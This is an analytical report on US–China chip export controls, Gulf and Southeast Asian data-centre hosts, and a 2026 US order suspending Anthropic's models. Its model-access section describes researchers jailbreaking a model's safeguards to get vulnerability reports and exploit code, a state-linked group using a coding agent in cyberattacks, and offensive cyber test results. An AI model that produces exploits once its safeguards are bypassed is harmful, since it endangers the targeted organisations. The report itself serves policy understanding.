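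On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* links the halt to Beijing's import restrictions, while The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* stresses demands from American lawmakers. Either could be right, so outsiders cannot tell which government, if either, stopped the trade.

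### New curbs and a summit in November 2026

On 3 November the Democrats, many of whom wanted stricter chip controls, won both houses of Congress. The investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed had also exposed the Commerce Department to criticism. Huang, the best-known opponent of strict controls, resigned on 12 November, and BIS released its rule on remote access four days later. It acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to its press release, cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

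Beijing responded within a day. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Its statement, printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), also said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. That wording let Xi appeal directly to Trump, bypassing Trump's officials.

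Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, and they held talks the next day. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for a stable relationship. According to NDTV, the first official statements gave no starting date for the tariff cuts that the two sides had already negotiated on $30 billion of each country's imports. Neither side announced a change to the new chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop a spiral of further controls, and that bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

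While in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. He also called the H200 old and said that Blackwell would be obsolete in another year. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that Trump's term ends in January 2029, so only the shorter delay would leave the decision to him.

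The remark extends the reasoning behind the H200 sales, which is to sell China chips that the United States has moved beyond. A fixed order delivered two years late would have lost most of its value relative to American compute. Beijing could not count on even a late delivery, because a remark in an interview is not a binding commitment.

China's suspension of the minerals ban was due to expire on 27 November, but three days before the deadline China extended it to 27 January 2027. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, which would have cut off American buyers without any announcement. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while American agencies decided what they wanted, and that it had "many options".

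The extension came hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suggested that Beijing may have announced it early to send Trump a message. Wilder also thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University denied that the extension was a reward. He said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained "a re-escalation switch".

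The extension lasts only two months and ends seventeen days after the trade truce expires on 10 January, so Beijing can see what becomes of the truce before deciding again. For now, though, Washington has tightened a chip control and kept its mineral supplies, which means that China has yielded in this round or at least postponed its answer.

### Events after the summit

On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on countries with excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% tariff on China. Five days later China announced export controls on certain walking robots, starting on 29 December. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the official reason is that armies can use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The ministry did not present the controls as a response to the chip rule.

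The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* treats the curbs as retaliation for American restrictions on foreign-made robots from July. The timing also fits the dispute over chips, so the dates alone don't show why China imposed the curbs.

The robots give China much less leverage than the minerals do. Chinese firms shipped 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, but few factories use them yet, so no American production line would stop without them. According to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*, the controls cover only some joints and software, and robots that meet certain thresholds, such as a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour. The controls hurt China's own industry first, as shares in Unitree, which earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, fell by 8%.

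US congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had given it. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. None of the bills had yet become law.

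These bills could limit what China gains from its control of minerals. A president can suspend a BIS rule during a summit, as Trump did with the rule on subsidiaries, but he can suspend a law this way only if Congress gives him that power. China could still threaten the supply of minerals to American factories, but Trump would have fewer chip concessions to offer in return.

Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Washington was still complaining that Beijing had not eased rare-earth supplies as it had promised in Busan, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Sky News Arabia. If the complaint is justified, China had been using its licensing system to keep some pressure on American firms throughout the truce. Licensing suits this purpose because officials can delay applications without announcing a new policy.

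### What made Washington give way

Some observers think China's control of minerals forced the American concessions. Others attribute them to American politics, and above all to Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China. The table compares the conditions under which Washington made four decisions.

| American decision | Mineral supplies at the time | Pressure inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
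| July 2025: H20 sales may resume | Rare-earth controls in force, factories short of magnets | Nvidia argues for sales |
| November 2025: rule on subsidiaries suspended | China suspends its wider controls in the same deal | Exporters would have had to trace the owners of their buyers |
| December 2025: H200 sales approved | Wider controls and the minerals ban already suspended | Nvidia lobbies for months |
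| November 2026: remote access restricted | Ban still suspended, but due to return in 11 days | Election defeat, criticism of the Commerce Department |

The mineral shortage explains the first two decisions fairly well. The concessions followed it within weeks or months, and a cabinet member described the H20 decision as an exchange for minerals. His account is not conclusive, since an official who has given in to a company may prefer to call the result a bargain with China.

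Trump's approval of the H200 is harder to explain this way, because China had already suspended its wider controls by then. If China had used its minerals to obtain H200s, it is also odd that it then kept most of them out. Perhaps Beijing wanted the right to buy the chips without depending on them, or changed its mind as domestic chips improved. The approval may also have been a delayed concession in return for what China agreed to at Busan.

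Nvidia's influence is easier to see in that decision. In late 2025 it campaigned against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the bill was dropped from the defence package after Huang met Trump, and the H200 approval followed within weeks. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it. Banks is not a neutral witness, and the order of events does not prove that the meeting determined the outcome.

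The decision of November 2026 is also evidence against explaining American policy by minerals alone. China's share of gallium production had not collapsed since Busan, yet American policy went from loosening to tightening. The balance of power within Washington had changed much more than that share. Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the new rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. His explanation is convenient for Beijing because it makes Chinese restraint look like patience with a divided government instead of weakness.

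A defender of the minerals explanation could reply that a threat loses force when the target doubts that the other side will carry it out. American officials may have judged that Xi would not wreck the truce days before a summit, with a party congress to prepare for in 2027. American firms may also have used the year of suspension to stockpile minerals. Testing this would require figures for their stockpiles before and after the truce, and evidence that officials relied on those stockpiles.

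The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of minerals makes a president look for something to concede, and a company with access to him can make sure that its own product is among the possible concessions. The H20 probably came back this way. In December 2025 the company's pressure seems to have been enough without a shortage, and by November 2026 that pressure had weakened while mineral supplies continued.

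Four decisions by one administration cannot show how much each cause mattered. Trump took part in all of them, so his liking for deals could explain some of what looks like the effect of leverage. His most important talks with Xi were private, and the first full account of the Shenzhen meeting came only from the Chinese side. Disputes with countries that have no minerals to withhold offer a useful comparison, because mineral leverage cannot explain any concession they win from Washington.

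## The record of states that host or buy American chips

Most countries that want advanced AI chips make none and have no mineral whose loss would disrupt American factories within weeks. Data centres drew several of them into the dispute anyway. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centres in these four countries rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

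Malaysia's data centre capacity grew fast enough to alarm Washington. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the country had been adding about three gigawatts over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Industry estimates from November 2026 put Malaysia's capacity at only 1.4 gigawatts, so Patel probably included unfinished sites.

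### What a host can offer

Land and electricity attract companies, but they give a host little influence over the American government. Johor's data centre industry grew partly because neighbouring Singapore, short of both, stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. A cloud company may need Johor's power supply, but the American government would lose little if the company built in Texas instead.

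Capital and alignment matter more to Washington. A rich state can pay for data centres in the United States as well as at home. It can also promise to keep chips away from China, remove Chinese equipment or let American companies run the machines.

A host can also threaten to buy from China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office retracted the remarks a day later without explanation. BIS had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules. Huawei also has few chips to spare, because its forecast output for 2026 is 1–2% of the American figure and Beijing wants Chinese companies to use those chips at home. A host can therefore credibly threaten to buy a few thousand Ascend chips, but not to replace Nvidia.

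### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to set terms for every country at once in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have given the United States and 18 partners almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, and denied access to China, Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, fell into a middle tier with a national cap.

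The standard cap for each country was about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each. A company could escape the cap by winning American approval as a "national validated end user", which would have given it more than six times its country's allowance. To qualify, it had to tighten its compliance and reconsider its business with embargoed countries. Companies without approval would have competed for the chips allowed under the cap. Washington could thus have bargained with individual companies over alignment, without needing an agreement with their governments.

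Governments in the middle tier objected. The tiers divided the European Union's single market, with Germany in the first and Poland in the second. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's complaint was especially awkward for Washington because Poland is a NATO ally that spends heavily on American weapons.

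BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the decision amid protests from industry, partners and allies. Because all of them opposed the rule, the decision does not show whether Poland could have obtained this outcome without Nvidia. The new administration also preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time, and Trump landed in Riyadh to do so on the day of the announcement.

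The text of the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, so companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026.

### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates had cheap energy, plenty of money and ties to China that worried the US government. Its leading AI company, G42, is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, and had worked with Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to gain access to better American technology.

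A larger agreement followed during Trump's visit in May 2025, when the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first big project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

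In return, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to bring their security rules closer to American ones. They had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would take about a quarter of the Emirates' output each year, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the United States will receive.

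Saudi Arabia followed a similar course with Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched the day before Trump arrived. Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 of its GB300 chips first and several hundred thousand over five years.

Export licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 scores about 36,000 TPP, each company's allowance equals some 80,000 H100s, more than the Diffusion Rule's standard cap for a whole country. G42's allowance is about a third of what it would have received in one year under the reported agreement. Washington still holds back the rest and can set new conditions before it approves the next batch.

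The Emirates' legal position improved in July 2026, when BIS amended its country groups. Officials now presume they will grant licences for most advanced chips sent to the Emirates, as The Legal 500 explains. No licence is needed if every recipient and user is on a list of approved entities. But these privileges do not override the limits on serving Chinese customers, and they do not protect data centres from attacks like those in the Gulf in 2026.

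### The rule of November 2026

The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips by country. The Trump administration focused instead on the customer in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. Officials will consider applications case by case.

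A cluster at that limit, about 760 H100s, draws only about one megawatt before cooling. A Chinese company below the limit can adapt a model or serve a modest number of users, but it cannot train a competitor to the strongest American models in any useful time. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that rate, 760 chips perform 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the size of training run singled out in the Diffusion Rule.

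The limit may be loose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that BIS did not clearly settle whether an operator must add together the compute it rents to separate restricted customers. If it doesn't have to, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building. Capacity across several sites is combined only if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

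There is also an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. This could matter a great deal in Johor, where ByteDance is probably the largest tenant. The same chips can also train language models, so enforcing the exemption's limits depends on the information that operators give BIS.

BIS requires separate licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whomever a data centre serves, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. American-owned recipients are exempt but still need a licence to serve restricted customers above the limit.

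The exemption changes who controls compute in the five countries. Even if the number of chips in Malaysia stayed the same, American operators would probably control a larger share of them. Their advantage may not last, because Trump has also spoken of restricting American companies' data centres abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider it unclear what policy would follow.

| Country | Under the Diffusion Rule, never enforced | For shipments since 19 November 2026 |
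|---|---|---|
| Germany | No national cap | No licence for the destination |
| Poland | National cap | No licence for the destination |
| India | National cap | No licence for the destination |
| United Arab Emirates | National cap | Licence with presumption of approval, or none for approved entities |
| Malaysia | National cap | Licence, unless the recipient is American |

The worldwide limit on serving restricted customers applies in all five countries. Poland and India did better than they would have under the old rule, without a deal like the Emirates'. But close relations with Washington do not protect every industry. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, and that those without "approved" status face immediate disruption.

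The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirm took place on 19 November. Some press reports differ. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as effective immediately on 16 November, when BIS released the text, while The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* still described the control on data centres as "soon-to-come" on 1 December.

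The confusion may come from a 90-day transition for data centres that already served restricted companies. Those data centres must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and an application is not enough. Operators that keep serving these companies without one face "future export restrictions", which again means that they lose access to new chips but keep running the ones they have.

BIS went further and claimed that its October 2023 rule had already banned supplying chips to foreign data centres for Chinese tenants. National Law Review expects this to surprise many companies in the region, which had treated such rentals as legal. Morrison Foerster considers the agency's position on past projects open to challenge. If that position holds, operators could face penalties for business they did before November 2026, and would have another reason to settle with Washington quickly.

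Host governments face pressure too. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. A government that ignores evasion in one data centre therefore risks its wider trade with the United States.

### How the host countries and companies answered

Malaysia's position had begun to shift before the rule appeared. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company accused of sending chips to China, was not under investigation. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* describes a data-centre industry already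 bracing for American controls, and cites industry sources who estimated that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market.

After BIS released the rule, Johari told data centre operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On the same day he said he was seeking clarification from Washington and would notify 117 approved data centre projects once he had it, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply." The government also pledged to tell operators not to host or serve companies that Washington had blacklisted. In 2024, during a dispute over Iran, Malaysia's home minister had told American officials that his country recognised only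 United Nations sanctions.

Malaysia then found that it lacked the information to enforce the American rule. It does not require a licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones abroad, but this requirement reveals little about chips whose owners never apply. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers.

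New rules meant to fill part of the gap will require data centres to report their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import that are under American export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) explains. The ministry also plans to collect information about customers, but had no details of the Chinese ones when it announced this. A wider data centre bill may reach Parliament in 2027. Many operators rent out only space and power, so they may not know who ultimately uses the machines, and most of them are bound by confidentiality agreements.

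A Malaysian law that covers only American-controlled chips directly serves American policy. It would do little to help Malaysia plan its electricity supply, for instance, because Huawei chips use power too. But it also leaves operators free to install Chinese chips without declaring them, which preserves a little of the alternative that the deputy minister had to retract.

Singapore cooperated but did not accept all the blame. It confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, but said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans in 2025. The American agencies gave a different impression, saying they had carried out on-site checks with Singaporean police that June. Both accounts can be true, since the two sides could have visited an office together without sharing their files.

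YTL Power, whose parent is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, in the week before the rule because investors feared that Megaspeed might be a large customer. Nvidia's contracts already limited Chinese business to 49% of its cloud partners' services before BIS restricted Chinese access by law.

The threat to Malaysia's economy as a whole is smaller. Data centre and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026 (123.5 billion of 350.4 billion ringgit). Yet CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expected the rule to take only 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in its worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumed six months of disrupted operations and the postponement of a quarter of construction. The effect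 may be this small because much of the investment goes on imported machines, which add little to Malaysia's output.

### A European and an Indian attempt at compute sovereignty

Some governments have tried to own more of the compute they use. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025, belongs to a joint programme of the European Union and its member states. The French company Eviden built it, and European researchers decide what runs on it. Its main part uses about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. A smaller part was designed around Rhea, a European processor whose delivery was delayed until after the opening. Rhea also depends on a foreign factory, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

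India chose to subsidise access to computing power instead of building one state-owned machine. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, private companies rent out chips in their own data centres, and the state covers part of the cost for Indian researchers and start-ups. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips, mostly from Nvidia and other American designers, for less than a dollar an hour each.

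Both programmes give domestic institutions control over where the chips are, how they are run and which law applies to them. If an American cloud company closed its customers' accounts, JUPITER and the Indian data centres would keep running. Neither programme gives its government control over the supply of chips, and neither is large. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources described as waiting in Hong Kong are about 16 times as many chips as the Indian programme had, and 25 times as many as JUPITER.

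India's design spreads chips across several operators, which protects users if one company fails or raises its prices. JUPITER is more useful for training a single large model, because its chips work together in one place. Either is worth having for a government that mainly fears losing access overnight. A government that wants to keep up with the leading laboratories would have to replace and enlarge its clusters every few years, and it would need Washington's continued consent to get the chips.

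### When hosting gives leverage

The Emirates obtained better terms than Malaysia partly because they could pay and partly because their ties to China gave them something to trade. G42 gave up relatively little by removing Huawei equipment, and Washington valued the removal highly. In this kind of exchange, according to Wagner's argument, a supplier can get a political concession that it values more than money. Poland was already aligned with the United States and had no comparable concession to offer.

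Malaysia's ties to China were harder to give up, because Chinese customers filled so much of its data centre capacity. Washington threatened the whole country's supply of advanced chips and offered nothing in return for the concession. Losing some tenants would do less harm than losing the chips, and Malaysia complied quickly. This is what one would expect from a dependent state that is not a rival of its supplier and has little reason to fear that one concession will invite an attack.

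Malaysia controls access to the evidence of where the chips are. American officials cannot enter a building in Johor without its consent, and only its customs officers can search containers in its ports. Washington needs this help to locate the chips, just as Malaysia needs Nvidia's list of buyers. Malaysia could ask for faster licences in return for inspections. Its bargaining position would be stronger if it already collected the information its ministers are now requesting from Washington.

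A host country becomes dependent when it commits more to the site than the supplier does. If a data centre's building and power lines last twenty years and its chips last five, the operator will need four sets of chips. A host that has built power stations for the site therefore depends on a favourable decision in Washington each time the chips are replaced, while an American company can send its next chips to another country. A host has the most influence when companies cannot easily move, because other places lack spare electricity or because the host is paying for the project, as Abu Dhabi is.

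## Disputes over access to AI models

A country that relies on an American AI model can lose access to it in an evening, whereas a country barred from buying American chips can keep its existing data centres running for years. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Within hours, the company had shut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in the world.

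### How refusing a model differs from refusing a chip

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw access without stopping goods at a border, and the customer is left with no copy to run. The developer can also see what customers ask, which a chip maker normally cannot. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A foreign ministry might dislike this data retention as much as the risk of losing access.

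Losing access to an AI model often does less harm than its suddenness suggests, because the customer can switch to another model. The customer is worse off by the difference between the model it wanted and the best one it can still get, plus the trouble of switching. When a developer refuses access, this gap appears in full on the first day, but it need not widen as long as other developers keep releasing better models. Under a chip embargo, the gap starts at nothing and widens every month.

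### Controls before June 2026

The first American control on AI models was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced. It covered only copies of the weights, so a foreigner could query a hosted model without a licence.

AI developers also restricted access themselves. OpenAI began blocking users in China from its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned from China or another unsupported country, wherever they operate. The US Commerce Department adopted nearly the same ownership test for its Entity List later that month. Such bans are hard to enforce against users who hide their identities. Also in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model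 did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

Concern about such attacks led developers to restrict their strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive work. By early June, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The countries included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea. Anthropic gave access to organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health, so a country could be included because a single power company had access.

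Britain had a different kind of early access through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before release. The US government wanted to do more of this testing itself. Compliance Week reports that an executive order of 2 June provided for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it.

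### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the letter arrived. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the general public. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then bypassed ("jailbroke") some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

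The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded by requiring a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so Americans lost access to the models too.

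The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and said all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Lutnick's letter gave no reasons to check it against. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, from a single source: officials may have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could train its own model on the answers. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the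 company.

Access returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Selected organisations in over fifteen countries |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations, with talks on others continuing |

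In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. A German engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again while Anthropic's partners in Germany were still waiting for access.

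The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

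### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this letter's breadth as unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

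The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia, which is a much weaker reason to refuse a hospital in Toronto than a user in Beijing. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's powers.

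Another difficulty was the department's old view that remote use is not an export, which it had applied to software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the order's legality depends on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly anyone else. Some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them.

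Lifting the order did not settle whether a customer's remote use counts as an export. In November, the department restricted remote access to chips by regulating their shipment to the data centre, so it did not have to call the customer's use an export. It cannot restrict access to a hosted model this way, because the developer ships nothing.

### The reaction of allied governments

The order came three days before a G7 summit in France. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for French AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that American AI companies would lose value if Washington could switch them off overnight. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure.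 Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that the European Union and Canada drew similar lessons about depending on American companies. It also shows how far Europe lagged, with Mistral, France's leading AI company, seeking a valuation about one-fortieth of Anthropic's.

Several delegations discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partner" status that countries or companies could hold, but the summit ended without an agreement. The order was lifted after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Complaints from allies may have hurried the decision, but the allies received no public guarantee against another cut-off.

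In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Events support him, since Washington demanded nothing from its allies and Americans lost access as well. This is only partly reassuring for allied governments. A government can weigh a threat against the concession demanded, but in June no concession by Paris or Tokyo could have kept the models running, because the dispute was between Washington and a company.

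On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Woodward and Rogoyski expect that the United States could use such exemptions to ask for political concessions, as it did with the Emirates over chips. That has not happened in the June case, in which Anthropic made the known concessions.

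### How far behind the alternatives are

Refusing a customer access to a model matters less if the customer can download one nearly as good. In 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. Chinese companies now publish many of the leading open-weight models, so these figures also roughly indicate how far China's public models trail the American ones. They do not cover models that Chinese laboratories have not released.

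A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
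| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the results in the right-hand column. When Fable 5 blocks a cyber request, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 therefore lost less cyber capability than the table implies, while a Glasswing partner that lost access to Mythos 5 lost much more. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

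The lag also helps explain why a developer might release a model to defenders first. If similar capability becomes freely available in four to seven months, power companies and banks have about that long to find and fix their weaknesses. An order that takes the model away from foreign defenders leaves them less time to do this, without delaying the next open-weight model that attackers will use.

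A government could afford to run a model such as Kimi K3 domestically, but it would still need chips. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits each would take up 2.8 terabytes, or all the memory of 35 H100 chips. Its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, these would cost about $1.9 million, before servers and power, and a government with many users would need many such sets.

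### Training on a rival's answers

Competitors can also narrow the gap through distillation. American developers forbid this in their terms of use and have accused Chinese laboratories of doing it anyway. They regard it as a way to get the results of expensive research for the price of a subscription. Critics often reply that the developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking permission.

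Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is hard to prove because answers from popular models circulate online and can end up in anyone's training data. A developer can close suspicious accounts and limit each customer's queries, but a rival can open more accounts through intermediaries. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer that fears it has a reason to release its best model late or to few customers, which would also make honest foreign customers wait. The rival still needs compute to train on the answers, which is one reason American officials connect distillation with chip controls.

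### American talk of restricting Chinese models

After Kimi K3 appeared, US officials considered restricting American use of Chinese open-weight models on national security grounds, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about these models with policymakers. Other American companies objected. On 22 July an association writing on behalf of 179 founders and member companies asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and who uses it. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models.

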